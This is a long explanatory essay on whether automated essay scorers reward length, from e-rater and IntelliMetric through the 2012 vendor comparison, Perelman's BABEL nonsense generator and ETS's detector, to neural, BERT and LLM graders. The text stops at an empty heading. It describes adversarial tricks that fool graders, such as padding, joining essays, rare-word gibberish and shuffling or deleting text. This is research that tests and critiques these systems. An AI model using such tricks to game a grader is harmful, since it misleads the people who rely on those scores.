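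E-rater can influence the result even though its score never enters the average. Suppose readers are evenly split on whether an essay deserves a 3 or a 4, so two readers would give it 3.5 on average. If e-rater gives it a 4 and the first reader does too, the result is 4. If the first reader gives it a 3, a second reader also scores it, and the average is equally likely to be 3 or 3.5. The expected result is therefore 3.625. If e-rater gives the essay a 3 instead, the expected result is 3.375. A one-point difference in e-rater's score changes the expected result by a quarter of a point, because it affects whether a second reader scores the essay.

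Padding matters most when it raises both the human reader's score and e-rater's. If both give a padded essay a 4 instead of a 3, nobody else reads it. Crude repetition is less of a problem because the readers in the 2001 study gave it low scores.

ETS acknowledges that little is known about how raters think when they score. It says that admissions and licensing tests typically use more than one human rater because human scoring has known limitations. If e-rater served as the check on the human score, nearly six in ten GRE issue essays would have only one human rater.

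## Length in other commercial scoring systems

ETS published enough about e-rater for outsiders to estimate how much an extra sentence added to a score. Its competitors published much less, so critics had to work from the scores alone. An English teacher at Seton Hall University in New Jersey altered students' essays and resubmitted them to see how the scores changed. Perelman got data on how closely scores followed word count from a much larger 2012 comparison of nine vendors' programs with human readers.

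### WritePlacer Plus

Seton Hall used WritePlacer Plus, the essay part of the College Board's ACCUPLACER placement tests, to help decide which new students could take College English and which needed an intensive version of the course. Vantage Learning's IntelliMetric program scored the essays from 2 to 12, and most colleges set the pass mark at 8 or 9. According to Vantage, the program's scores were within a point of human scorers' scores at least 97% of the time.

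Edmund Jones and Nancy Enright, both directors in the English department, suspected that IntelliMetric gave too much weight to length. Vantage kept the program's criteria secret, so for *ACCUPLACER's Essay-Scoring Technology* Jones examined the scores themselves. He and two other instructors sorted 149 placement essays by score and picked out those that seemed much better or worse than the rest of their group. The weak essays with high scores tended to be long. IntelliMetric gave a 9 to a 486-word essay about computers whose sentences were so confused that Jones would have put its writer in the intensive course.

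Jones then ran a regression on 221 randomly selected essays. Word count accounted for 85% of the variance in their scores, a correlation of 0.92. Students' results on a separate test of sentence skills explained only one more percentage point. Jones had expected length to matter, but not nearly this much.

Length's 85% share of the variance in IntelliMetric's scores is more than twice the 39% that Kobrin and colleagues found for human scores on the SAT, but some of that gap is expected because human scores contain random disagreement and a program's scores don't. If a program sets its weights by regression and includes length as a feature, length's share of the variance in the program's scores equals its share in the readers' scores divided by the square of the correlation between the two sets of scores. If IntelliMetric worked this way and correlated with readers at 0.85, then 85% for the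 program would correspond to about 61% for the readers, which is still high but close to what Perelman estimated for 25-minute essays.

Perelman attributes the link between length and scores mostly to timed tests, but WritePlacer Plus had no time limit. The students were still writing on a topic they hadn't seen before, with instructions to produce 300 to 600 words. The link can therefore be very strong without time pressure, at least for scores given by a program.

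#### Altering the essays

To find out whether IntelliMetric rewarded length itself, Jones changed real students' essays and resubmitted them.

| Original | Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two essays | Joined into one | 6 and 6 | 9 |
| Two essays on opposite sides of a question | Joined into one | 7 and 7 | 10 |
| Two essays on different topics | Joined into one | 7 and 7 | 9 |
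| Concise essay of 176 words | Padded to 276 words | 6 | 8 |
| Essay of 305 words, mostly with spelling and other mechanical errors | Corrected | 6 | 8 |
| The confused 486-word essay | Corrected only for spelling and mechanics | 9 | 10 |
| The same essay | Rewrote about half the words | 9 | 10 |
| Essay of 398 words with 46 errors of many kinds | Corrected | 9 | 9 |
| Well-argued essay of 364 words | Put its 21 sentences in random order | 8 | 8 |
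| Essay of very short paragraphs | Reordered to spoil the argument | 7 | 7 |

IntelliMetric always gives the same text the same score, so random variation can't explain these changes. Rounding could turn a small improvement into a one-point gain, but it can't account for a gain of two or three points.

Jones's padded essay comes closest to the experiment Kobrin and colleagues had proposed. Jones added 100 words of sentences that each restated the previous one, and the score rose by two points, enough to pass at a college with a cut-off of 8. On the SAT, which has a scale of the same length, 100 extra words were associated with about 1.3 more points. The tests differ and Jones padded only one essay, but the gain from repetition was at least as large as the difference associated with ordinary words on the SAT.

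Joining two essays roughly doubled the length and raised the score by two or three points. WritePlacer Plus also gives separate scores for five qualities, and the essay that switched topics halfway through received a 9 for focus. Putting sentences in random order did not lower the overall score, although Vantage claimed that IntelliMetric examined transitions and the relationships among an essay's parts.

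Factors other than length also affected scores. Correcting mechanical errors in the 305-word essay raised its score by two points without making it longer, and an unaltered 298-word essay scored a 9, higher than the well-argued 364-word essay. The errors that seemed to matter were mainly those a spelling checker would catch. Correcting 46 errors in the 398-word essay, many of them in word choice or phrasing, did not change its score.

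Jones still considered WritePlacer Plus generally reliable for placing students. The average score from his three readers matched the program's exactly on 103 of 138 essays and was within one point on another 33. The readers had learned the scale from essays grouped by the program's own scores, so their agreement with it is not fully independent. But the agreement suggests that length and quality usually went together among students who had no particular reason to pad. Jones concluded that sheer fluency mattered more in writing than anyone had expected.

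Jones also considered whether the fault lay with the human scorers whose marks Vantage had used to train IntelliMetric. ACCUPLACER's chief reader had looked at the confused 486-word essay and agreed that it deserved a 9. If the company's readers were used to valuing development over readable sentences, the program may have reproduced their preference accurately. Either way, students could exploit the scoring by writing more, since none of the essays over 373 words among the 208 that Jones examined himself scored below 8.

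### Nine vendors and eight sets of answers

The largest public test of commercial programs came from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a competition the Hewlett Foundation sponsored in 2012. Mark Shermis, dean of education at the University of Akron, and Ben Hamner reported the results for nine vendors, including ETS, Pearson and CTB/McGraw-Hill. In their conference paper, they claimed that the programs could produce scores similar to those of human readers. The university made a stronger claim in its press release, describing "virtually identical levels of accuracy".

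The data were 22,029 answers to eight questions from tests in six American states. The ASAP 2.0 essays are a different collection. The vendors received 60% of the answers, with their human scores, to train their programs. The researchers then compared the programs with human readers on 4,343 new answers, 304 to 601 per question. They reported exact and adjacent agreement, plain and quadratic weighted kappa, and correlation.

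Perelman's *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024) disputes almost every part of the claim. It first appeared in 2013 and was reprinted in Kelly-Riley, Macklin and Whithaus's *Considering Students, Teachers, and Writing Assessment*. The next table uses the figures he compiled from the paper. Set 2 appears twice because readers scored content and style (2A) separately from grammar and spelling (2B).

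| Set | What readers scored | Final human score | Exact agreement, two readers | Exact agreement, median program | Correlation, two readers | Correlation, median program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writing | Both readers' total | 64% | 44% | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 2A | Writing | First reader's | 76% | 68% | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 2B | Writing | First reader's | 73% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Content | Higher of the two | 72% | 69% | 0.77 | 0.72 |
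| 4 | Content | Higher of the two | 76% | 65% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 5 | Content | Higher of the two | 59% | 68% | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 6 | Content | Higher of the two | 63% | 64% | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 7 | Writing | Both readers' total | 28% | 12% | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 8 | Writing | Both readers' total | 29% | 16% | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The readers had higher exact agreement than the median program in every set except 5 and 6. The median program had a higher correlation in five of the nine rows, so each side could cite a measure that supported it.

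#### What the programs had to match

Perelman's main statistical objection is that Shermis and Hamner compared the readers with each other but compared the programs with the final human score. In sets 3 to 6, that score was usually the higher of the two readers' marks, and a program can learn to take advantage of this.

When an answer is on the border between 3 and 4, and each of two readers is equally likely to give it either mark, the readers will agree half the time. But the final score is the higher of their marks, so a program that always gives such answers a 4 will match it 75% of the time. The program will seem more accurate than a reader even if it is no better at judging answers. Perelman (2017) acknowledges in *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* that Shermis later disputed how much this mattered. Using the higher mark probably affects exact agreement more than correlation, because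 moving borderline answers up a point doesn't change the overall ranking much.

Set 2 allows a fair comparison because both the second reader and the programs had to match the first reader's score. The second reader's correlations, 0.80 and 0.76, were higher than the best programs' correlations, 0.74 and 0.71. The second reader also had higher exact agreement than any program.

Perelman's objection is less convincing for sets 1, 7 and 8, where the final score was the two readers' total. Measuring exact agreement puts the programs at a disadvantage in these sets. In set 1, a reader chose among six marks, while a program had to pick the right total from eleven. The 64% and 44% in the table are therefore not comparable, although Perelman counts them in the readers' favour.

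The correlations for these three sets overstate how well the programs agree with a single reader, because adding two readers' marks cancels out some of their random error. Multiplying each program's correlation by the correlation between a single reader and the total approximately corrects for this. The median programs then correlate with one reader at about 0.74, 0.73 and 0.61, compared with 0.73, 0.72 and 0.61 between the two readers, so the typical program agreed with a reader about as well as another reader did.

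Programs matched human readers on some of the writing tasks, at least by correlation, but not on set 2. Even where they matched, the agreement is weak evidence of validity, given Attali and Burstein's warning about length-only scoring.

#### The missing tests and the replies

Shermis and Hamner reported no tests of statistical significance. Perelman pointed out that nine vendors, nine sets of scores and five measures produce 405 figures, some of which will look impressive by chance. This is a good reason to distrust the best score in any column, but it matters less for the median of nine programs. A correlation of 0.75 from 500 answers has a standard error of about 0.02, so chance is unlikely to explain the programs' shortfall of 0.09 in set 2, but it could easily explain their lead of 0.03 in set 6.

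Shermis told Inside Higher Ed that he had not done a regression analysis because the vendors' conditions did not allow it, and that others could analyse the results further. The researchers later released the raw scores for seven of the nine vendors. Randy Bennett, who held a research chair at ETS, and Mo Zhang reanalysed the study in 2016. According to Perelman, they showed that the human readers were more reliable than the programs.

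Shermis's recommendations were more cautious than the publicity. The Joint Education Oversight Committee's *Comparative performance of Artificial Intelligence Engines in scoring state assessments* (2018), a review for Ohio's legislature, quotes his advice to two groups of states that were developing new tests. He considered the best programs ready to serve as a second reader in high-stakes tests, and possibly as the first reader in low-stakes ones, if further validity studies supported this. He also wrote that the technology could not yet assess whether a writer had made a good argument.

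### Word count against the vendors

Perelman returned to the results in a 2014 article, *When "the state of the art" is counting words*. He measured how much variance word count shared with the programs' scores and with the readers' scores in each set. Both figures were highest in set 5, where the Joint Education Oversight Committee reports that word count shared up to 80% of its variance with the programs' scores and just over 60% with the readers'.

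Length accounted for 60% of the variance in the human readers' scores for this set, which means a correlation of about 0.78. The two readers' scores correlated with each other at only 0.75. The nine programs' scores correlated with the final score at between 0.65 and 0.84, with a median of 0.81. A word count would therefore have nearly matched the typical commercial program and easily beaten the worst one, MetaMetrics's Lexile Writing Analyser. The comparison is approximate because Perelman's figure for human readers may not refer to the same final score, but it suggests that most programs added little to what length already predicted.

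The results for the other sets are probably similar. Word count correlates with human scores at about 0.70 on average across the eight questions, while the vendors' median correlations in the table average 0.75. The squared correlations, which measure shared variance, are 49% and 56%. Set 8 is an exception because its human scores are noticeably less related to length.

Lexile did badly because it measures the general complexity of a text, while the other programs were trained on scored answers to each question. It agreed with readers less than they agreed with each other on every measure in every set, except on two measures in set 8. Its weak results don't show how well a program can do when its developers fit it to the readers' scores.

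The gap between 80% and 60% is weak evidence that the programs gave length more credit than the readers did, because the rule used above for IntelliMetric predicts an even larger gap. Dividing 60% by the square of the median program's correlation with human scores gives about 91%, and using the best program's correlation gives about 85%. A regression that gave length exactly the credit implied by the readers' scores would therefore follow length at least as closely as these programs did. These percentages are only rough expectations, since vendors may not have used ordinary regression and had to round their predictions to whole numbers.

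#### Answers marked for content

Set 5 is also an odd choice of evidence about essays. Perelman himself stressed that the readers of sets 3 to 6 scored only how well students had understood a text. The answers in sets 3 to 7 averaged between 99 and 173 words, often just a paragraph, and only sets 1, 2 and 8 contained longer essays.

In set 6, for example, students read about a plan to dock airships at the top of the Empire State Building and described the obstacles its builders faced. The scoring notes listed eight acceptable points, such as violent air currents and a law against airships in the area. Perelman thought he could write a program to score these answers by counting key words and phrases, even with the little he remembered from a 1967 programming class.

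An answer that names four obstacles deserves a better mark than one that names two, and it will usually be longer. In content questions like this, length can correlate closely with quality even if no reader prefers long answers. The Ohio review argues more generally that a fuller response gives more evidence to justify a score. But a student could reach the same length by repeating one obstacle four times, and nobody in the 2012 study submitted altered answers to see how that would score.

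Perelman argued that including these questions made the study a poor test of how well programs score writing. By the same reasoning, the highest figures in his 2014 analysis are weak evidence of whether programs overvalue length in essays.

The researchers had also removed all paragraph breaks before the programs scored the answers. Perelman objected that this made it impossible to judge how writers had organised their paragraphs. Removing the breaks may have made the programs look worse than they would in normal use. Programs that relied on paragraphing would also have had to depend more on other features, possibly including length.

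### The Gettysburg Address

Shermis has also reported that early scoring programs gave 2s and 3s to Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, which is 271 words long. That is just 19 words shorter than the average SAT essay in Kobrin and colleagues' study, and the trend in that study would give an essay of that length about 3.4 out of 6. Length alone might explain a 3 on such a scale but would not so easily explain a 2, although critics of machine scoring can take both scores as proof that the programs penalised brevity.

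Features other than length could also have lowered the score. The Address is a speech, not an answer to an examination question, and it has none of the parts a program like e-rater would expect, such as a thesis with three supporting points. A trained reader who applied a school scoring guide strictly might not have given it a 6 either. The example shows that a program can give admired writing a low score, but not that length was the reason.

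### What the vendors kept secret

For IntelliMetric, such experiments are the only evidence of how length affects a score. Vantage never told Seton Hall which features the program measured or how much weight each had. Jones's padded essay might have gained two points because IntelliMetric counted words directly, or because the extra sentences raised a measure of development, as they could in e-rater. Without the formula, we can't tell which explanation is right or predict whether another essay would gain as much.

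There is even less evidence on the other programs in the 2012 comparison. Apart from e-rater, few had public descriptions detailed enough to show how length affected their scores, and two vendors did not allow even their anonymous test results to be released. A Pearson vice president refused a reporter's request to let Perelman try its Intelligent Essay Assessor, saying, "He wants to show why it doesn't work." Perelman wrote in 2017 that vendors other than ETS no longer gave academic researchers access to their programs.

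## Nonsense essays from the BABEL generator

Jones padded, joined and shuffled his placement essays, but they still consisted mostly of sentences that a student had written to make a point. In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates created a program that generates essays with no meaning at all. The undergraduates were Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard, who had surveyed SAT candidates when he was 14. Their program, the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, turns one to three keywords into an essay of about 500 words.

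Perelman had tried to fool scoring programs before, but their defenders replied that an expert writer could do this and a student could not. In *BABEL Generator*, a page on his website, Perelman explains that he decided to try using another computer, since it was less intelligent than any student. He called this a reverse Turing test. Page's version of the Turing test was meant to show whether a program could score essays as people do, while Perelman's was meant to show whether it could tell people's essays from gibberish.

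### Writing for the features

The team designed BABEL largely around ETS's published description of e-rater's second version, which gives higher scores to essays with long and rare words, few errors and many recognisable parts. They needed only four weekly meetings. Perelman writes that the scoring programs were much less sophisticated than the team had expected.

Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) report in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* that BABEL builds on the Dada Engine, a program that generates random text from a grammar. The grammar is a set of rules for building sentences, with slots that the program fills from lists of words. Some of the templates are easy to spot in the published samples. Essays about teaching, careers, history and holidays all open with the claim that the subject has never been, and never will be, some unlikely adjective. Later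 sentences mention a class the writer supposedly took, or begin with a transition such as "additionally". The keywords and their synonyms recur throughout, which makes the essay look on topic.

One essay that e-rater gave a 6 includes the sentence "The reprimand should, in any case, be rapacious, abhorrent, and enthusiastic." The sentence has long, uncommon words, correct spelling, sound syntax and a transitional phrase. But another essay with a 6 contains "a affirmation" and the invented verb form "enlightenmented", which supports Perelman's complaint that e-rater misses many grammatical errors.

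The team had access to four scoring programs: e-rater, LightSide, My Access (a classroom version of Vantage's IntelliMetric) and EASE, which MIT developed for the online-course provider edX. Perelman reports that all four gave the gibberish high scores. The team could not test Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor because Pearson had refused Perelman access in 2012.

His detailed results are all for e-rater, and the evidence on the other programs is mostly anecdotal. Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper In Less Than A Second* repeats a report in the Chronicle of Higher Education that one essay got 5.4 out of 6 from My Access. *A computer program to write your essays* (Brancaccio and Abendschein, 2014) includes a complete essay that got 5.6 out of 6 from a grading tool marketed to schools.

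### Scores from the GRE practice site

According to TIME, ETS was the only company that let Perelman try its grader in 2012. Perelman says that ETS later offered access only if it could review anything he published about the tests and have its name removed. So his team paid to use ScoreItNow, ETS's practice site for the GRE, where e-rater scores an issue essay and an argument essay from 1 to 6.

BABEL's essays are about 500 words long because some of the other programs had that limit. E-rater accepted up to 1,000 words. To make longer submissions, Perelman generated two essays from the same keywords and randomly interleaved their paragraphs.

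His table lists 20 sets of essays, though he describes the experiment as 19 pairs. Two sets are incomplete because he forgot to submit one argument essay, and one issue essay of 1,071 words got a 0 and a notice that it was too long to score accurately. That leaves 38 scores on eight questions. Fourteen of the sixteen essays that got a 6 had between 950 and 999 words. The next table sorts all 38 scores by essay length.

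| Words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481 to 536 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558 to 858 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 896 to 946 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 955 to 998 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

No essay scored below 4, and none under 896 words scored a 6. The correlation between length and score is 0.74, but it depends on the lengths Perelman chose to submit and can't be compared directly with correlations among candidates' essays. If length made no difference, a split at 950 words at least as lopsided as this one would occur by chance about once in 1,300 tries. That figure slightly overstates the evidence if Perelman chose the cutoff after seeing the scores.

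The link between length and score is clearest in the six essays on whether competition or cooperation is better for society. Their lengths were 491, 558, 858, 896, 990 and 998 words, and their scores were 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6, respectively. But of two 998-word essays on a national curriculum, one got a 5 and the other a 6, so e-rater's scores also depended on something other than length.

### What made the longer essays score higher

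A single top score is enough to show that e-rater didn't require an essay to mean anything. The scores don't by themselves show that length produced the top scores, because all 38 essays, long and short, were full of rare words and stock transitions. Perelman submitted no long nonsense essays without these features, so we can't tell whether a 950-word one would have scored a 6. The shortest essays got a 4 without interleaving, and at about 500 words they were already much longer than the average SAT essay of 290 words.

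The interleaved essays come closer to isolating length. The same program generated both halves from the same keywords, so e-rater's error rates and its averages for vocabulary and word length should have changed little when the essay doubled in length. However, the number of paragraphs also roughly doubled, and so probably did the number of parts that e-rater counts under organisation. The extra credit most likely came from those additional parts. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more words from the effect of more paragraphs, and ScoreItNow's scores don't show how much each feature contributed.

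ETS researchers had tested vocabulary separately. Cahill and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Bejar, Flor, Futagi and Ramineni, who replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. E-rater's score stayed the same for 80 to 90% of the essays. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, far fewer than BABEL uses. A few memorised words would gain a candidate little, but the experiment didn't test the effect of a great many.

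Separating the effect of length from that of rare words would require scoring short and long versions of the same nonsense essay, each written once in rare words and once in ordinary ones. Higgins and Heilman did something similar in 2014 with three open-source programs for scoring short answers. They changed real answers in one way at a time, by adding length, words from the question, or general academic words. Some of these simple changes affected scores considerably, but the size of the effect varied widely between programs.

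### The live exam

Unlike the GRE itself, ScoreItNow has no human readers. ETS's *ScoreItNow! Online Writing Practice Service for the GRE General Test* warns that a practice score does not exactly predict performance on the real test. In KQED's 2018 report *More States Opting to Robo-Grade Student Essays by Computer*, Perelman again got a 6 for a BABEL essay. The ETS researcher Nitin Madnani points out in the report that a human reader also scores every live GRE essay.

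ETS has changed how it uses e-rater's score. In 2014 it used the score only to check the human reader's. *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* (Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman, 2017) describes this as still the practice and proposes combining the human and machine scores instead. By March 2020, according to a passage from ETS's website that Perelman quotes, the final score was the average of the two if they closely agreed. If they didn't, a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores.

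Accounts from 2020 differ somewhat. In *Automated test grading has moved way past Scantron bubble sheets*, Scott (2020) asked Andreas Oranje, an ETS vice president, whether e-rater was a check on the human reviewer, and Oranje said that ETS used it that way. He may have meant only that a large disagreement brings in another reader, which is true of both methods.

A BABEL essay would fail under either method. A reader would presumably give it a 0 or a 1 and e-rater a 5 or a 6, so it would go to a second reader. Perelman's statement that e-rater provides half the final score is correct for the method on the website in 2020, as long as the two scores agree, but not for the method in use when he built BABEL.

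The change matters more for padding than for gibberish. Suppose a human reader gives an essay a 4 and padding raises e-rater's score from 4 to 5. If ETS counts a one-point gap as close agreement, the candidate's final score rises from 4 to 4.5, even though the reader gave no credit for the padding.

### ETS's detector

Cahill and her co-authors set out to detect BABEL essays automatically. They used five writing tasks from three high-stakes tests, chose 20 questions for each task and generated at least 1,000 essays per question, more than 100,000 in total. Perelman identifies the tests as the GRE, the TOEFL and probably Praxis, a test for teachers.

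The researchers first scored the essays with the 2014 version of e-rater. Most got a 4 or a 5, and none triggered an advisory. They then tried a 2016 version, which added measures of grammaticality, coherence and, for one task, the use of source material. Both sides have described the newer version's scores, with Perelman relying on the published charts.

| Set | Task | Change, according to Cahill and colleagues | Newer scores, according to Perelman |
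|---|---|---|---|
| A | Take a position (graduate school) | Many more 3s | Mostly 4s, the rest 3s |
| B | Evaluate an argument (graduate school) | Many more 3s | Mostly 3s, the rest 4s |
| C | Take a position (teacher training) | Minor | About 75% 5s |
| D | Give an opinion (English proficiency) | Many more 3s | 4s |
| E | Compare two sources (English proficiency) | None | Almost all 5s |

The two accounts of set D are consistent only if most of its essays still got a 4. Perelman says all five sets used a scale of 1 to 6. If the English-proficiency essays used the TOEFL's scale, which has a maximum of 5, nearly all the gibberish in set E got the top mark. Cahill and colleagues themselves say the newer scores were still much higher than the essays deserved.

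Their explanation is that e-rater adds up feature values without considering whether those values are normal for a human writer. In all five sets, BABEL used such rare words that its vocabulary values didn't overlap with those of real essays, and e-rater treated this as very sophisticated vocabulary. The new coherence measure was little help because it is based on transitions and chains of related words, and BABEL produces both. In set B, the gibberish and the real essays had similar coherence values.

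The detector uses the same features differently, in a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree classifies an essay through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features, and the forest uses the majority classification. The researchers trained the detector on 165,070 essays, slightly more than half of them from BABEL and the rest by real candidates with similar e-rater scores. It correctly classified all 41,260 essays in a separate test set. The vocabulary feature alone separated the two groups within each set, which makes the perfect result less remarkable.

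A detector also should not flag essays by honest candidates. The researchers ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests, and it flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. (Their abstract gives 76, which is the number for set E alone.) Human readers had scored 89 of the 90 as 1 or unscorable, and the other as 2.

In one of the flagged essays, the writer calls the test's reading section the "perusing" section and writes "characteristic predators", apparently meaning "natural predators". The writer may have replaced words in a prepared answer with supposed synonyms, in an unsuccessful attempt to disguise copied text or inflate its vocabulary.

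### Whether detection answers the criticism

Perelman replies that the detector addresses a problem that does not exist, because no candidate can bring BABEL into an examination room. He built BABEL to expose how e-rater scores, not to help anyone cheat, and detecting its output does not change the scoring formula. He predicts that the detector will almost certainly miss students who use BABEL's methods themselves, by padding their essays and memorising long, rare words.

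ETS's figures support him on length. The researchers compared BABEL essays with real ones on each feature, using a statistic that is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Vocabulary had a value of 1.00 in every set. On the two graduate-school tasks, development had a value of only 0.26 and organisation 0.42 and 0.44. Length enters the score through development and organisation, and on both features BABEL essays looked much like real essays with similar scores. The detector can therefore recognise BABEL essays mainly by their vocabulary, and would be unlikely to flag an essay padded with ordinary words.

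Cahill and colleagues concede much of this. They call BABEL an extreme case and say that nonsense mixed with reasonable text would be harder to identify, although they doubt it would fool e-rater as successfully. They also tried a more general approach, measuring how closely an essay's words are related in meaning. They represented each word by a list of 300 numbers, derived from its use in news articles, and averaged the similarity of every pair of content words in the essay. BABEL essays scored about 0.09 to 0.10 on this measure and real essays about 0.10 to 0.14. The groups were nearly separate in four sets but overlapped considerably in set E. The average ignores word order, so Jones's essay would get the same value if its sentences were shuffled.

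ETS has a better answer than the detector, which is Madnani's argument to KQED that if someone can work out everything the program looks for and include it in an essay, "that's no longer gaming, that's good writing". BABEL did exactly that and wrote nothing of value, but the claim is more plausible for human candidates. A GRE candidate has 30 minutes for each essay, so writing 950 words means typing 32 words a minute without stopping to think. Few people could keep that up in varied, correctly spelled sentences unless they were fluent writers or had memorised much of the text, which ETS's researchers suspected some candidates from mainland China of doing.

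Human readers don't check everything either. A GRE tutor told KQED that he trains students to invent studies and professors, often with great success. Madnani said that ETS sees a lot of this, but that readers may have only two minutes per essay and wouldn't check such details. SAT readers could not penalise invented evidence either. Quick scoring in general is therefore vulnerable to it, but a human reader would notice if the sentence containing it made no sense.

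This defence depends on a person also reading the essays. ETS's *e-rater Scoring Engine* acknowledges that the program "doesn't have the ability to read" and says that ETS uses it with human ratings on the GRE and TOEFL. Madnani was not speaking for Utah, which let a program alone score the vast majority of its school essays in 2018 and sent about 20% to a person. Utah's assessment coordinator told KQED that one student got a good score for a page of the letter "b". Others copied a good paragraph four times or padded their essays with long quotations from the source text. The students found these tricks without a generator, and the state had the program adjusted after each discovery, much as ETS did after BABEL.

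## Length in neural and language-model essay graders

The programs in the earlier sections mostly scored essays on features that their developers had chosen, such as error rates or the number of main points. In a neural network, nobody chooses the features. The network turns an essay's words into numbers and combines them through many layers of arithmetic to produce a score, and training adjusts those layers until the scores come close to human readers' scores. It has no separate weight for length that a critic could look up. Researchers have to infer the effect of length from the scores, and they can ask three different questions:

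1. Do longer essays score higher when people write normally?
2. Does an essay's score rise when someone pads it?
3. Do long nonsense essays score well?

The same grader can treat length, repetition and nonsense differently. Suppose a grader counts each relevant point in an essay once. Its scores will correlate with length, because an essay with six points is usually longer than one with two, but repeating a point gains nothing and nonsense gets no credit. Another grader might only check whether an essay contains the words that good essays on the topic tend to contain. Repeating a paragraph wouldn't raise that grader's score, since the words are already present, but nonsense containing the right words could score high.

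### Neural scorers and altered essays

In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) tested five scorers on answers to the eight questions from the 2012 vendor comparison. One was EASE, the feature-based program that had given BABEL's gibberish high scores in Perelman's tests. The other four used neural networks. The researchers added, deleted or rearranged text in 2,600 students' answers, changing up to a quarter of each. The additions included repeated sentences, song lyrics and unrelated facts. They also submitted essays from BABEL.

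The table shows results for four of the scorers. The last column is the average mark for nonsense over the eight questions, scaled so that the lowest possible mark is 0% and the highest is 100%.

| Scorer | Effect of added text | Average mark for nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| SkipFlow | Small changes | 34% |
| LSTM | Lowered about 91% of scores | 45% |
| EASE | Small changes | 65% |
| Memory network | Raised about half of scores and lowered the rest | 81% |

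The LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time, was the best at penalising additions. When it lowered a score, the drop averaged 27% of the scale, but it still gave nonsense almost half marks. The fifth scorer, based on Google's BERT language model, gave nonsense 92%, including an average of 5.6 out of 6 on one question. Kabra and colleagues write that almost all the scorers gave nonsense at least 60% of the scale, but by their own figures only three of the five did so on average.

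Students' answers to four of the questions averaged under 200 words, so BABEL's essays were probably very long for those tasks. But the researchers didn't compare long nonsense with short nonsense, so the essays' length may not explain their marks.

Another of their comparisons comes closer to isolating the effect of length. They inserted text into answers, either letting the answer grow or keeping its total length the same. When the answer could grow, about 12% more of the scores rose if the new text came at the start and 7% more if it came at the end, but there was no difference if it came in the middle. Length may not explain the whole gap, because keeping the total constant means removing some of what the student wrote.

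Three of the five scorers gave more than half of the answers a higher score after the final sentences were deleted. A scorer that mainly counted words would have given the shortened answers lower scores.

Kabra and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge altered answers. About 72% scored answers with repeated sentences lower than the originals, and 14% scored them higher. The average drop was 16%, the smallest for any of the eight alterations in the survey. But reviewers in the NeurIPS trial by Goldberg and colleagues rated padded text higher. One likely reason for the difference is that Kabra's participants also saw the original answer, which makes repetition obvious, whereas each NeurIPS reviewer saw only one version.

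#### Deleting and shuffling words

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, studied why large changes to essays often had little effect on their scores. Using SkipFlow, a memory network, and their own BERT-based scorer, they estimated how much each word in an answer contributed to its score, then deleted the words that contributed least.

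A quarter of the words could be removed before the BERT scorer's agreement with human readers fell by more than 5%. Removing 40% changed the memory network's scores by less than 1%. The remaining text was often ungrammatical. Shuffling the sentences changed scores by an average of 10% for SkipFlow, 2% for the memory network and 3% for BERT, and about half of the changes were increases. Two experts in language testing reviewed a sample of the altered answers and agreed that deletion and shuffling should lower the score.

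Singla and colleagues conclude that the scorers treated an essay as a bag of words whose order hardly mattered. This counts against their validity, but the results also suggest that the scorers were not simply counting words, since a word counter would have given much lower scores after 40% of the text was deleted. Length could still have a smaller effect, because the researchers chose to delete the words that mattered least.

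Perelman attributed BABEL's success partly to its rare words. Singla and colleagues found no evidence that rare words helped with their scorers, which tended to give common words positive credit and unusual ones negative credit. Nonsense may therefore have scored well on neural systems for a different reason than on e-rater.

#### Training a scorer to catch bad essays

Some designers tried to prevent these failures by training on deliberately bad essays. *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* (2019) describes what appears to be the BERT-based scorer that Kabra and colleagues tested. The scorer learned to recognise essays with shuffled sentences and essays on the wrong topic, and gave both extremely low marks. But it gave BABEL's essays, which have grammatical sentences and keep repeating words from the topic, higher marks than any of the other four scorers did.

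Kabra and colleagues added altered answers to the scorers' training data, with lower target scores based on their human survey, but this helped only slightly. *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* (2024) describes a later system that flags off-topic essays while it scores. Its developers report that it could detect BABEL essays and fluent but irrelevant essays from other programs. Its ability to detect inserted speech excerpts depended on how many sentences the developers had added.

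### Language models given a scoring guide

All of these neural scorers learned from human scores, but a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can score essays from written instructions alone. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, published in 2026, tested this approach with five openly available models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. It did not include the leading commercial models.

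The models scored three collections of essays:

- ASAP 2.0 has 24,728 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, each with a holistic score from 1 to 6. The students wrote about texts they had read, and the essays average 363 words.
- ELLIPSE has 6,482 essays by English learners, with separate scores for six qualities, from cohesion to grammar.
- DREsS also contains essays by English learners. The study used 8,487 of them, scored for content, organisation and language.

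The researchers gave the models a short prompt with only the names of the qualities and the scale, or the full scoring guide. The best model was the middle-sized Llama, which has 70 billion parameters. On ASAP 2.0, the full guide raised its quadratic weighted kappa with human scores from 0.53 to 0.60. On the other two collections, the short prompt worked better, perhaps because the model handled long descriptions of several qualities poorly.

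#### How closely the scores followed length

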